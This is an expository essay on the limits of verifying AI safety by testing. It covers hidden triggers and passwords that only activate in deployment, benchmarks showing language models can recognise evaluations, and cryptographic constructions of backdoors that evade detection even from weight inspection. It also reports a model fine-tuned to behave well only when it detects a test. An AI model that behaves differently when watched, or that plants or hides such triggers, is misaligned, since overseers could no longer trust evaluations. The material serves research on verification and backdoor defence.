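In the proof, a secret random function assigns each input a number between 0 and 1, and the input is a trigger if its number is below ε. Any new query then hits a trigger with probability ε, however the verifier picked it. Earlier answers don't help the verifier find a trigger, because until a query hits one, the answers are the same as the safe model's. The chance of at least one hit in m queries is at most mε.

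The bound contains ε rather than δ because the random function doesn't depend on which inputs people use. On average, triggers make up a share ε of deployment inputs, just as they do of any other inputs, so the two models' risks differ by only εL. In the earlier example, the bound is 0.000225, about 500 times smaller than for random tests. A verifier that skipped the tests and called every model safe would be off by only 0.001 on average.

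δ can be much larger than ε only if the triggers are concentrated among deployment inputs, and a verifier that can produce such inputs will test on them. If half of them are triggers, the chance that ten tests all miss is 1 in 1,024. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) gives a toy example in which an agent has to cross a grid that contains deadly lava. All 1,000 test layouts have visible guardrails, but half the layouts in deployment don't. The agent takes the safe path where it sees guardrails, and a shortcut through the lava where it doesn't. More tests with guardrails will never expose this behavior, but a verifier that thinks of removing them needs only one test. A large gap between δ and ε can therefore escape a verifier that chooses its own tests only if deployment inputs contain something that the verifier cannot guess.

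### A trapdoor function and a password

In Srivastava's third theorem, the secret is the trapdoor of a *trapdoor one-way function*, a one-way function f that anyone with the trapdoor can invert. The model's input is a pair (x, π) of n-bit strings, and the pair is a trigger if f(π) = x. Each test draws x and π independently, so it hits a trigger with probability 2^−n. In deployment, someone with the trapdoor draws x and computes the π for which f(π) = x, so every input is a trigger and δ is 1. According to the theorem, no efficient verifier without the trapdoor has more than a negligible advantage.

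It also requires that the verifier be unable to compute f. Otherwise the verifier could pick any π, compute x = f(π), submit the pair, and hit a trigger with its first query. Srivastava points this out and calls the condition essential.

With this condition in place, however, the hardness of inverting f seems to contribute nothing. One-wayness protects a secret from people who can compute the function, and this verifier doesn't know which function the model uses. Deployment doesn't need the trapdoor either. The construction requires f to be a one-to-one mapping from the n-bit strings onto themselves, so choosing π at random and computing x = f(π) produces pairs with exactly the same distribution.

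One-wayness alone doesn't guarantee that the verifier fails. RSA, the textbook trapdoor function, raises π to a fixed power and takes the remainder on division by a large number. Since 1 raised to any power is 1, the pair (1, 1) is a trigger for every key, so a verifier can submit it without knowing anything about the key. Srivastava's proof covers inverting f, computing f and guessing uniformly at random, but not this query. The theorem is still true, because it requires only that some suitable class of models exists, and a simpler construction shows that one does.

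Suppose every input has a 128-bit field, and the unsafe model misbehaves exactly when the field contains a secret random password. In deployment, the software around the model inserts the password into every request, so δ is again 1. The verifier is query-bounded but has unlimited computing power, and it knows everything about the design except the password. Since the password is one value among 2^128, m queries find it with probability at most m/2^128. For a trillion queries, that is about 3 in 10^27.

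The limit is statistical, so it needs no hardness assumption, yet it leads to the same conclusion as the trapdoor theorem. If the password has n bits, an efficient verifier can make only polynomially many queries, so its chance of finding the password is at most a polynomial divided by 2^n, which is negligible. A verifier with unlimited computing power but the same number of queries also fails. Goldreich's result that such limits require one-way functions therefore doesn't apply, because it concerns cases where a verifier with unlimited computing power could distinguish the models from what it sees.

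The limit thus depends on the number of queries and on the verifier's ignorance of deployment inputs. The verifier's computing speed makes no difference. A single recorded request from deployment would contain the password, so the verifier could expose the model by replaying it. Access to the weights would also help if they store the password in readable form. Computational hardness matters when the model stores only the output of a one-way function applied to the password, or when it checks a digital signature, as in one of Goldwasser and colleagues' backdoors.

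Srivastava gives a positive result for verifiers that can look inside the model using a *probe*, a procedure that reads from the model's internals whether the model is treating an input as a trigger. But the theorem also gives the verifier random samples of deployment inputs, and these are more useful than the probe. Suppose the probe correctly classifies 90 percent of triggers and 90 percent of other inputs, and the verifier must estimate the risk to within 0.05 with 95 percent confidence. The theorem's formula then requires about 62,000 deployment inputs and as many test inputs. A verifier without access to the weights could instead run the model on deployment inputs and average the losses, which would require about 740 inputs by the same statistical inequality.

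### Behaviour away from the trigger

All these bounds assume that the two models behave identically on every input that is not a trigger. Someone who wants to hide a trigger can guarantee this by putting a safe model inside a program that first checks for the trigger. But when a model learns its conditional behaviour in training, the training changes weights that the model also uses on ordinary inputs, so its answers to those inputs need not stay exactly the same.

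Even a small difference in ordinary answers can be more informative than the trigger. Suppose the safe model uses some phrase in 10 percent of its ordinary answers and the unsafe one uses it in 12 percent. A verifier that judges a model unsafe when the phrase appears in more than 11 percent of answers is wrong about one time in six after 1,000 tests, and at most about one time in a thousand after 10,000. The length of the password doesn't matter, because the verifier never needs to find a trigger.

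A real verifier would struggle to use this difference, though. It doesn't know which phrase to count, and it has no safe twin of the model from which to learn that 10 percent is normal. It may have an earlier version of the model that it trusts, but harmless training also changes how often a model uses a phrase. Differences on inputs without the trigger therefore weaken the impossibility proof but don't provide a working test.

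Srivastava lists the assumption of identical behaviour as a limitation, and refers to a later proposition for the case of partial leakage. But that proposition still assumes identical answers away from the triggers. It varies only c, which measures how far apart the two models' answers are on the triggers. Its proof also derives a bound for chosen tests that contains a factor of 1 − c, so the bound is zero at c = 1, where it should reproduce the original result. How much leakage the limits can tolerate therefore remains open.

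### Whether models can tell tests from deployment

A model doesn't need a password if it can recognise deployment in some other way, but the gap between δ and ε is limited by how well it can do this. Checking whether an input is a trigger is one way to tell deployment inputs from test inputs, and its advantage is δ − ε. The gap is therefore at most the total variation distance between the distributions of the two kinds of input. If the model must recognise triggers efficiently, the gap is at most the largest advantage of any efficient method of telling the two kinds apart. Indistinguishability helps the verifier here, because a model that cannot tell tests from deployment has to behave alike in both.

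Santos-Grueiro proves a related bound. Let I be the information, in nats, that a model's observations carry about whether it is in a test. The total variation distance between its behaviour in tests and in deployment is at most √(2I). If I is 0.02, the distance is at most 0.2. The main theorem of the same work is less informative. It shows that if two models agree on every interaction in a finite test and differ elsewhere, the test cannot tell them apart. To show that such models are easy to make, Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply perfectly when the prompt explicitly signalled an evaluation and less reliably when the prompt only implied one.

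Researchers have also measured how well existing models recognise tests without special training. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 language models 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. For each transcript, a model answered up to five questions about whether it was looking at a test. The researchers had chosen each model's questions from a pool of 20 by how well they worked on a sample. A transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to an evaluation.

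They report the AUROC, the probability that a random evaluation transcript scores higher than a random deployment transcript, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The results ranged from 0.76 (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5) to 0.89 (Claude Opus 4.6). Within each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best. In 2025, Needham and colleagues found values of up to 0.83 on an earlier benchmark with 1,000 transcripts and nine models.

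An AUROC of A guarantees that some cut-off on the score has an advantage of at least 1 − √(2(1 − A)). That is 0.31 for the weakest models here and 0.53 for the strongest, so a model that acted on its score could behave quite differently in tests and in deployment. But tests might still catch it. To get through a hundred random tests with a better than even chance, a model must mistake fewer than about 0.7 percent of tests for deployment. The AUROC doesn't determine how much of real use a model could recognise at that error rate. The benchmark also has only 413 evaluation transcripts, too few to measure an ε of 0.001 reliably.

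Some of the measured ability may also come from how the researchers collected the transcripts. In a separate experiment, six models judged one another's deployment transcripts, and which model wrote a transcript accounted for 11.25 percent of the variance in scores. Every judge rated Claude Opus 4.5's transcripts the most typical of real use. The benchmark's deployment transcripts came from public collections, which may not resemble the traffic that any one company receives. On the other hand, the test may have understated the models' ability, because nobody checked whether they answered honestly and a model could have concealed what it could do.

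Researchers have also found evidence of test awareness that comes from models' internals and doesn't depend on their answers. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) reports that models internally represent the difference between tests and deployment without being trained to. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found the same in all six models it studied. At the best layer, a linear classifier separated evaluation prompts from deployment prompts with an AUROC above 0.7. A model could recognise a test without behaving differently in it, but Li and colleagues cite several experiments that connect the two. When researchers altered the internal features linked to test awareness, the models' safety-relevant behaviour changed.

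One way to narrow the gap is to build tests from real conversations. A team at OpenAI proposed removing the last reply from a conversation and having the model under test write a new one. Li and colleagues replaced up to nine of the last messages this way, but conversations that had begun with different model families still differed. The method should work better for a company that starts from conversations with its own model.

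### What more queries can and cannot settle

Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) confirm in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* that limits of this kind don't depend on computation. Their verifier has unlimited computing power and must count the inputs on which a model fails. They place the failures in one block of consecutive inputs, at a random position. With T queries, the verifier cannot reliably tell a perfect model from one that fails on a share 1/(4T) of all inputs. Srivastava's bounds relate queries to rarity in the same way. The limit holds even for models that could be fully described in fewer bits than the verifier has queries.

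A different kind of simplicity does help. A *parity function* reports whether an odd number of the bits in a fixed subset of the input are 1. If a verifier knows that a model computes some parity function, and the correct answer is always 0, then the model is either right on every input or wrong on exactly half of them. If it is wrong on half, ten random tests will miss every error with probability 1 in 1,024. Finite tests can therefore certify a model known to belong to a class in which every model that fails at all fails often. Wu and colleagues don't identify such a class among realistic models, and they expect their negative result to extend to neural networks, including the transformers behind current language models.

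The results for average performance are more encouraging. If the verifier knows how inputs are distributed in each of several deployment settings, it can use one pooled set of tests for all of them, giving more weight to inputs that are more common in the setting being evaluated. The number of tests it needs depends mainly on how much the settings overlap, and grows only logarithmically with the number of settings.

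Companies often update a model after testing it, and *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) proves that even unlimited black-box queries cannot certify how a model will behave after one further training step. A model that multiplies its input by two weights, w₁ and w₂, shows why. It returns its input unchanged when both weights are 1 and also when w₁ = 10 and w₂ = 0.1, so no query can distinguish the two versions. But a training step changes each weight in proportion to the other. A step that lowers both weights of the first version to 0.99 lowers those of the second to 9.999 and 0. The first version then returns about 98 percent of its input, and the second always returns 0.

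Bakman and colleagues produced the same effect in language models. They trained models that passed standard black-box tests of privacy, honesty and resistance to harmful requests, but failed them after a single training step on harmless data. A verifier that has a copy of the model and knows the planned update can apply it before testing, but cannot do this for updates that someone else will choose later.

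## Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

A black-box verifier cannot guess a long password, but a verifier with the weights may be able to find it in them. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues asked whether a trainer could hide a trigger even from a verifier that reads every weight. Until then, researchers had called a backdoor undetectable when existing detectors missed it, but they kept building detectors that caught earlier backdoors and backdoors that evaded those detectors. The 2022 paper formally defined undetectability and proved, under cryptographic assumptions, that some backdoors meet the definition.

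The opening example is a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving or rejecting loans. The bank tests the model on applications it has held back and finds it accurate. But the company has kept a secret key that lets it get any application approved by altering it slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the requested amount. The company can then sell this service to applicants. The bank's test doesn't reveal the backdoor, because ordinary applications almost never contain such an alteration.

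### The definitions

A backdoor consists of two efficient algorithms. The first replaces normal training and outputs a classifier and a *backdoor key*. The second uses the key to turn any input x into an input x′ within a fixed distance of x that the classifier puts in the opposite class. The backdoor is *undetectable* if, whatever the data, the classifiers from this altered training are computationally indistinguishable from those of normal training. In the distinguishing game, P is the distribution of classifiers from normal training, and Q is the distribution from altered training.

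A backdoor has *black-box undetectability* if efficient verifiers with black-box access cannot detect it, and *white-box undetectability* if those with white-box access cannot detect it either. Both kinds of backdoor must leave accuracy practically unchanged, because measuring accuracy on fresh data is an efficient test.

White-box undetectability also requires some randomness in training. If training always produced the same model from the same data, a verifier with the data could repeat the training and compare the two models.

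A backdoor can also be *non-replicable*, meaning that seeing it in use barely helps an attacker imitate it. Even if the attacker can ask the key holder to alter as many inputs as they like, they become at most negligibly better at finding a new pair of nearby inputs in opposite classes. The definition compares success with and without this help because many classifiers have such pairs even without a backdoor. An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a classifier get it wrong.

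The attacker must not return an altered input that it received. The published definition forbids this only for the second input of the pair, so an attacker could swap the two inputs and always succeed. Forbidding it for both inputs prevents this, and the proof below then works.

### From a checksum to a digital signature

Goldwasser and colleagues start with a backdoor that uses no cryptography. The altered classifier divides the entries of its input into n blocks and checks whether the number of non-negative entries in each block is odd or even. If the n results match a secret random string of n bits, one chosen entry of the input determines the class. Otherwise, the altered classifier returns the original classifier's output. Someone who knows the string can control the class of any input by changing the sign of at most one entry per block, plus the entry that determines the class.

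Like an n-bit password, this checksum is hidden from a black-box verifier, so a verifier that makes q queries detects it with probability at most q/2^n, however much computing power it has. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, note that one-way functions are enough for black-box undetectability, but the checksum achieves it with only a limit on queries and no hardness assumption.

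However, a verifier who has the weights can read the secret string and use the backdoor. Someone who knows how the classifier forms its blocks can also work out the string from a single input altered to trigger the backdoor.

A *digital signature* removes both weaknesses. The signer generates a secret signing key, used to compute a signature for any message, and a public verification key, which anyone can use to check the signature. The scheme is secure if no efficient algorithm without the signing key can produce a valid new pair of message and signature, except with negligible probability. This must hold even if the algorithm has obtained signatures on messages of its choice. Secure schemes exist if and only if one-way functions do.

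In the signature version, the altered classifier reads part of its input as a message and part as a signature. If the signature is valid, the classifier outputs the class the message specifies. Otherwise, it behaves like the original classifier. The backdoor key is the signing key, and the classifier contains only the verification key.

The altered and original classifiers can therefore differ only on inputs that contain a valid signature. If an efficient verifier could find such an input, a forger with only the verification key could break the signature scheme by building the altered classifier, running the verifier on it, and copying the signature from the input it found. The argument still works if the verifier reads the weights, because the forger can supply those too.

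The signature thus has an advantage over the checksum only when the verifier has the weights or has seen altered inputs. Even then, a verifier that reads the weights could recognise the signature check, because the construction is not designed to hide it. Goldwasser and colleagues show that a four-layer network can check one lattice-based signature scheme, and they suggest that such a network would look fairly natural, but they do not prove that it would escape notice. They do prove that an efficient verifier cannot find an input that triggers the backdoor. A verifier with unlimited computing power could find one by trying every possible signature.

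The proof of non-replicability is a simulation. An attacker without the key holder's help generates its own pair of keys, puts its own verification key into the classifier, and answers its own requests for altered inputs. Any new pair of inputs it finds cannot depend on a valid signature, since that would be a forgery. The pair therefore also works against the classifier with the original key, so the attacker did not need the key holder's help.

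### Weights that lie on hidden stripes

To hide the very existence of a backdoor from a verifier with the weights, Goldwasser and colleagues turn to a method called *random Fourier features*. It trains a network with one hidden layer. Each hidden neuron has a vector g of random weights and a random shift b, and for an input x it computes the feature

cos(2π(g·x + b)),

where g·x is the sum of the products of corresponding entries. Training leaves g and b as they are and adjusts only the weights with which the network adds up the features. The sign of the sum gives the class.

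With two inputs, each neuron's vector g is a point in the plane. In a network without a backdoor, the entries of g come from a bell curve with variance 1, so the points form a round cloud that is densest in the middle. In a backdoored network, the cloud has nearly the same overall shape, but all the points lie in thin, evenly spaced parallel stripes. With three inputs, the stripes become flat layers, and cryptographers call the distribution "Gaussian pancakes".

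The stripes are perpendicular to a secret vector ω, the backdoor key, and lie where g·ω is almost exactly a whole number plus one half. Adding ω to an input therefore shifts the argument of every cosine by an odd multiple of π, which reverses the sign of every feature. This reverses the sign of the weighted sum, which changes the class. Because the stripes have some thickness, the reversal is not quite exact, so the theorem assumes that no input has a sum extremely close to zero.

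The stripes are easy to see in the plane but much harder to find in many dimensions. With 1,000 inputs, ω has a length of about 63, so neighbouring stripes are 1/63, or about 0.016, apart in a cloud whose standard deviation is 1. Along any direction more than about a degree away from ω, the stripes blur into an ordinary bell curve. The probability that a random direction is within a degree or so of ω is below 10^−1,000. Existing detectors that look for directions with unusual variance fail because such fine stripes hardly affect the variance.

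A short reduction proves that no efficient verifier succeeds. Suppose the training method uses vectors from either a round cloud or a striped one as its random weights. The round cloud produces an honest classifier, and the striped cloud produces a backdoored one. A verifier that could tell the classifiers apart could therefore also tell the clouds apart. Giving the verifier the training data and the trainer's random choices doesn't help, because repeating the training with them produces the same backdoored classifier. The verifier would have to check where the random choices came from.

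Telling the clouds apart is a form of the *Continuous Learning With Errors* problem. In this problem, each random vector y comes with a number between 0 and 1. The task is to determine whether these numbers are random or are the fractional parts of y·ω for some secret ω, plus small errors. Keeping only the vectors whose number is close to one half produces the stripes.

Joan Bruna, Oded Regev, Min Jae Song and Yi Tang showed in 2021 that an efficient algorithm for this problem would give an efficient quantum algorithm for approximating short vectors in any lattice. A detector that worked on typical backdoored networks would therefore solve even the hardest lattice problems of this kind. Some evidence doesn't depend on lattices. Researchers have proved that algorithms which use the data only through statistical averages need more than polynomial effort to solve closely related problems.

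A verifier with unlimited computing power would almost certainly find the stripes by trying every candidate for ω on a fine grid and checking whether g·ω is within 0.01 of a whole number plus one half for every neuron. In an honest network, a single neuron has about a 2 percent chance of passing this check for a given candidate. With 10,000 neurons, the chance that all of them pass is about 10^−17,000, so even 10^6,000 candidates would almost certainly produce no false match. The total variation distance between the two kinds of network is close to 1, and the backdoor stays hidden only because the search requires too much computation.

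The key can also be sparse, changing only a few entries of the input. In a network with 10,000 inputs, for example, it might change 100 entries and have a length of 20. But the stripes then involve only those 100 entries, so the proof rests on a lattice problem in 100 dimensions instead of 10,000. The theorem gives no concrete bound for a network of this size.

Unlike the signature-based backdoor, this one is easy to replicate. The key holder always adds the same vector, so anyone who sees an input before and after the change can recover the key by subtracting one from the other. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a natural training method can have a backdoor that is both white-box undetectable and non-replicable.

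### A cloud stretched in a secret direction

The same approach works for networks whose hidden neurons are *ReLUs*, which output g·x if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The network here averages its neurons' outputs and compares the result with a threshold. The trainer stretches the round cloud of weight vectors slightly into an oval, instead of placing the vectors on stripes. This raises the variance from 1 to 1 + θ in a secret direction that involves only k of the d input coordinates. Adding a large enough multiple of this direction to an input pushes the average over the threshold. The backdoor can change decisions in only one direction, for instance from rejecting an application to approving it.

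Statisticians call the task of finding such a stretch *sparse principal component analysis*, or sparse PCA. The task is hard if the *planted clique* conjecture is true. The conjecture concerns a random graph with n points, in which a coin toss decides whether each pair is joined. Someone may then have picked k of the points and joined all of them to one another. The conjecture is that no efficient algorithm can detect whether this has happened if k is much smaller than √n.

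A verifier with unlimited computing power can check every group of k points in a graph for one in which every pair is connected. If n, the number of points, is 10,000 and k is 50, the probability that a random graph contains such a group by accident is below 10^−200, so any that the verifier finds was almost certainly planted. Sparse PCA can likewise be easy for a verifier with time to try every set of k inputs.

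Goldwasser and colleagues claim undetectability for too wide a range of parameters: any constant stretch and any k up to about √d, with roughly as many neurons as inputs. Suppose a network has 10,000 inputs and 10,000 neurons, with k = 10 and θ = 1. The weights attached to each of the ten secret inputs have a variance of 1.1 instead of 1. With 10,000 weights per input, the sampling error of the variance is about 0.014, so the ten inputs stand out by about seven standard errors. Chance would rarely produce a deviation of even five standard errors among 10,000 ordinary inputs, so a verifier can detect the backdoor by computing 10,000 variances.

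If k is 100, the excess variance is 0.01, which is less than the sampling error, so this test fails. For the same problem, *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) requires θ to be of smaller order than k√(log d / t), where t is the number of altered neurons. In the example, this expression is about 0.3 for k = 10 and 3 for k = 100. The ReLU result can therefore hold when k is close to √d. For much smaller k, the stretch has to shrink as the network grows, and the key holder must change the input more to compensate.

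### Why testing cannot certify robustness

A classifier is *robust* if it has no adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to change its answer. Suppose someone invents a training method that always produces robust classifiers. The signature construction turns any of them into a classifier in which every input has an adversarial example, and no efficient black-box verifier can tell the two apart. The usual way to test robustness is to search for adversarial examples, but an efficient search would find none in either classifier, even with access to the weights.

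A certifier that never certifies the backdoored classifier must also refuse the robust one, except with negligible probability. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that undetectable backdoors are a major obstacle to certifying robustness, for "any conceivable robust learning algorithm" as well as the existing ones. This follows from the signature construction for black-box verifiers, but for white-box verifiers it follows only if the training method has a white-box undetectable backdoor, which some methods might not. For example, if a method makes its classifiers robust by averaging their answers over noisy copies of the input, a verifier with the code can check for the averaging.

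The Fourier-feature backdoor is undetectable to white-box verifiers, but Bogdanov and colleagues question how useful its key is. They measure a backdoor's strength by comparing what the key holder can do with what the best efficient outsider can do. A strength above 1 means the key gives its holder an advantage over every efficient outsider. They report that the strength is below 1 for Fourier features, so outsiders can do better without the key. They credit Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with this observation.

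One likely reason is that the features change quickly as the input moves. In an honest network, the features of two inputs at distance r have an average correlation of e^(−2π²r²). This is about 0.8 at a distance of 0.1, less than 0.01 at 0.5 and a few billionths at 1, so the network's answers to two inputs at distance 1 are practically unrelated. An outsider who moves an input by 1 in a random direction should change its class about half the time, and can try again after a failure. The key always works on the first try, but it moves the input by at least 2.

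The ReLU network has a similar weakness. The average output of its honest neurons is close to the length of the input divided by √(2π), whatever the input's direction, so anyone can raise it by making the input longer. For θ = 1, an input of length 1 and a change of length 1.5, adding the secret direction raises the average by a factor of about 2.3, while lengthening the input by the same amount raises it by a factor of 2.5. Using the key raises the average more than lengthening the input does only when the change is longer than 2/θ.

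These results conflict with the claim by Goldwasser and colleagues that their backdoor requires far smaller changes to an input than natural adversarial examples, which they say require changes of about √d. That figure comes from theorems showing that, for any non-trivial classifier, typical inputs lie at most about √d from the boundary between classes. A particular classifier may have much closer adversarial examples, and Fourier-feature networks appear to have them.

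This matters for the first premise of the impossibility argument, which requires one safe and one unsafe system. If honest Fourier-feature networks have adversarial examples at a shorter distance than the backdoored ones need, a verifier that calls both kinds "not robust" is right about both. The construction still shows that an efficient verifier cannot tell whether the trainer planted a key, but it does not give an example of a robust network that looks the same as a fragile one to a white-box verifier.

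### Pre-trained image classifiers

Neither white-box construction covers the networks people use, which have many layers, all of them trained. In 2024, Kalavasis and colleagues extended white-box undetectability to larger neural networks and language models using *indistinguishability obfuscation*, which efficiently rewrites a program so that no efficient observer can tell which of two equivalent programs was the original. This technique is far too slow for practical use. Bogdanov and colleagues also point out that the honest models in this result must contain obfuscated circuits too.

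Choudhary and colleagues instead adapt the sparse-PCA argument to image classifiers that are already trained. Their backdoor adds a stretch in secret sparse directions to some weights in the network's final layers, and hides it with random noise. No one knows the distribution of weights that ordinary training produces, so they use a copy of the original network with only the noise added as the honest network for comparison. The two networks differ only by the stretch, and telling them apart is at least as hard as sparse PCA.

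The theorem makes three assumptions:

- Sparse PCA is hard in the range of stretches that the backdoor uses.
- The original network classifies almost all ordinary inputs by a clear margin.
- The noise is too weak to overcome that margin.

It also assumes that the number of altered layers stays fixed as the layers grow wider. Even then, it shows only that the advantage of every efficient test tends to zero, which is weaker than being negligible. For example, the advantage could be 1/log d. Choudhary and colleagues explain that the planted clique conjecture implies nothing stronger, and that subexponential-time algorithms for sparse PCA rule out the usual cryptographic guarantee.

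The backdoor was tested on three types of network and three sets of images. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the trigger produced the attacker's chosen class in 93.5 to 99.6 percent of cases. On a set of traffic signs, the average success rates for the three networks were between 61 and 75 percent. Three published detectors had an average advantage of 0.12 in distinguishing the backdoored networks from the noisy copies.

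But simply checking accuracy would have done better in some of these experiments. The noise alone lowered accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points, while the backdoor lowered it by up to 9.1. The largest drop was in a ResNet-18, a common type of image network, trained to read house numbers. The noisy copies averaged 94.3 percent accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.3, and the backdoored networks averaged 85.2 percent, with a standard deviation of 5.2. A verifier that flagged every such network below 93 percent would probably catch most of the backdoored ones and raise few false alarms. The test wouldn't work as well for vision transformers, because the backdoor lowered their accuracy by at most 1.4 points.

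The theorem concerns ever wider layers, so this doesn't contradict it. But if the drop in accuracy persisted as the layers grew, measuring accuracy would be an efficient test with a constant advantage, and either the hardness assumption or the proof would be wrong. The experiments therefore show that the backdoor can get past three particular detectors, but they don't show that detection is hard for networks of this size.

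The noisy copy also has to count as safe, and Choudhary and colleagues argue that it does because it gives the same answers as the original network. Their margin assumption covers almost all ordinary inputs, but not inputs with a trigger. In the experiments, the copy and the original agreed on between 97.17 and 99.97 percent of inputs, and the trigger rarely worked on either, at about the same rate.

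A verifier could reject any network whose weights show signs of added noise, even if the copy is safe. By Choudhary and colleagues' definition, rejecting a safe noisy copy is a false alarm. But honest developers have little reason to add such noise before releasing a model, so the rule might hardly affect them. The rule would fail if a verifier could not tell added noise from the irregularities of ordinary training, and the theorem does not address whether a verifier can.

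## Backdoors that leave the weights statistically unchanged

A verifier with unlimited computing power could detect the white-box backdoors of 2022 by searching the weights for hidden stripes or a stretched direction. Bogdanov and colleagues showed in 2026 that for another class of networks even this verifier does little better than guessing, because the weights of altered and unaltered networks have almost the same distribution.

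### Distant inputs with nearly equal outputs

The result covers networks that meet three conditions:

- The first layer multiplies an input of n numbers by a matrix of random weights from a bell curve, which gives m outputs. It compresses the input, so m is much smaller than n, and training never changes it.
- Training can shape the later layers freely, as long as they neither stretch nor shrink distances by much.
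- The inputs consist of whole numbers from a limited range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

A random first layer is a common way to compress data because it roughly preserves the distances between typical inputs, but it can't preserve all distances. Suppose the layer maps n = 1,000,000 input entries to m = 100 outputs. A *sign pattern* is a list of a million entries that are each +1 or −1. Adding a random sign pattern to an input shifts each output by about √n = 1,000. For small κ, the chance that all 100 shifts are below 1,000κ is roughly κ^100. Since there are 2^1,000,000 patterns, some should meet this bound even if κ is about 2^−10,000. These patterns change every entry of the input but shift every output by less than 10^−3,000.

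The backdoor key is one such pattern, z. For any input x, the key holder can compute x + z, which the first layer maps to almost the same outputs as x. The later layers can't amplify the difference much, so the final outputs are almost the same too.

This gives the key holder less control than the loan company had in the earlier example. The key can make a network ignore a change in its input, but the holder can't use it to choose the network's answer. Changing every pixel of a photograph by one is harmless because nobody would see it, but the first layer is linear, so large multiples of z work too. A key holder could obscure a photograph with noise, and a system that compares photographs would still report a match. Bogdanov and colleagues leave open whether a trainer could hide stronger forms of control in the same way.

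### Why the distance is small

To obtain a key, the trainer chooses the pattern and then draws the network's first layer at random from the layers that nearly cancel it. The result looks like an ordinary random layer, but its distribution is slightly different. A pattern is a *solution* of a layer if the layer nearly cancels it, and N is the layer's number of solutions. The trainer is more likely to draw a layer with more solutions, because more choices of pattern can lead to it.

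Suppose there were only three possible layers, equally likely in honest training, with 99, 100 and 101 solutions. The altered training would produce them with probabilities 99/300, 100/300 and 101/300. The total variation distance between the two kinds of training is then 1/300, or about 0.003. In general, altered training multiplies the probability of each layer by N divided by its average over honest layers, E[N]. The distance is therefore

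TV = ½ E|N/E[N] − 1|,

half the average relative deviation of N from its mean. If every layer had the same number of solutions, the distance would be zero. Symmetry guarantees this for some hash functions from number theory, but not for random real-valued weights.

How much N varies depends on how often two random sign patterns are both solutions. In a million dimensions, two such patterns are almost perpendicular, with a correlation of about 1/√n, or 0.001, so knowing whether one is a solution gives almost no information about the other. The probability that both are solutions is about 1 + m/(2n), or 1.00005, times the product of the separate probabilities. The excess, 0.00005, is the variance of N divided by the square of its mean, so N typically deviates from its mean by about 0.7 percent. Bogdanov and colleagues were surprised that the almost perpendicular pairs cause most of this variation.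 Pairs of similar patterns are more strongly correlated but far rarer.

The theorem bounds the distance by about √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithms. This is 0.01 in the example, and the more exact calculation gives about 0.003. The bound covers the whole network because the rest of the training is the same in both cases. An altered network's expected accuracy differs from an honest one's by at most the same distance.

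### Why outsiders can't find the pairs

The other half of the theorem depends on a hardness assumption. If a user finds two different inputs with almost equal final outputs, the first layer's outputs must also be almost equal, because the later layers don't shrink distances by much. The difference between the inputs is then a list of small whole numbers that the first layer maps almost to zero. Finding such a list for a random layer is infeasible if certain lattice problems are hard in the worst case. For sign patterns, the best known efficient method gets the shifts down to about √m, or 10 in the example, while the key gets them below 10^−3,000.

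The hardness result concerns honest layers, and a small total variation distance isn't enough to extend it to altered ones. At a distance of 0.003, an algorithm could succeed on 0.3 percent of altered networks and on no honest ones. The proof therefore uses the *Rényi divergence*, which here is D = ln(E[N²]/E[N]²), or about 0.00005. An algorithm that succeeds with probability p on altered networks must succeed with probability at least p²/e^D on honest ones. For example, a success rate of 0.003 on altered networks would imply a rate of at least about 0.000009 on honest ones. If p is non-negligible, so is p², which contradicts the hardness assumption.

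Bogdanov and colleagues note that an adversary with unlimited computing power could find the secret by exhaustive search. The trainer therefore has no advantage over others who can compute without limit. Cryptographic commitments have the same trade-off, because a commitment that hides a message from everyone can't bind an unlimited sender. But an unlimited verifier who listed every solution still wouldn't know whether the trainer had started from one of them.

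### A fact about the trainer

An honestly trained network and a backdoored one can have exactly the same weights. Both have pairs of distant inputs with nearly equal outputs, but only the backdoored network's trainer knows how to find them.

A verifier that could count all the solutions would learn very little about whether the network was altered. By Bayes' rule, the count N multiplies the odds of alteration by N/E[N], the ratio of the count to its expected value, which is typically between 0.993 and 1.007. A verifier that began with a 50 percent probability of alteration would usually end up between 49.8 and 50.2 percent. It could be certain that a network was unaltered only if the first layer had no solutions, which by Chebyshev's inequality happens in at most about one honest network in 20,000. It could never be certain that a network was altered, because honest training can produce the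 same weights.

Whether this makes safety unverifiable depends on what "unsafe" means. If a network is unsafe whenever such pairs exist, a verifier can correctly reject both kinds of network, as with the Fourier-feature networks. If it is unsafe only when somebody can produce the pairs, its safety isn't a property of the weights, because the network would become unsafe as soon as anyone found a solution, even though nothing in it had changed. Under this second definition, the impossibility argument applies to any verifier that sees only the weights.

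Bogdanov and colleagues suggest that a trainer could also use z legitimately, to prove that it trained a model. Anyone can check the claim by querying the model on an input of all zeros and on z, then comparing the outputs. Even after reading all the weights, an outsider running an efficient algorithm has only a negligible probability of producing a pattern that passes.

If the trainer showed z publicly, anyone could repeat the proof, so it would no longer establish ownership. The trainer could instead give a zero-knowledge proof that it knows a suitable pattern. Such proofs generally require a lot of computation, but the researchers expect an efficient version here because the statement is simple enough. However, a regulator that accepts this proof of ownership must also accept that the owner has a backdoor, because both use the same pattern.

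### Inspecting many models

The distance is small, but it isn't negligible in the cryptographic sense, because √(m/n) shrinks only polynomially. An efficient test comes close to the limit by adding up all the squared weights and outputting "altered" when the sum is low. This works because the weights leading to each output in an altered first layer nearly cancel along z, which lowers the sum by about 1 per output. In the example, the sum is about 100,000,000, the reduction is 100, and the random variation is about 14,000, so the test has an advantage of about 0.003.

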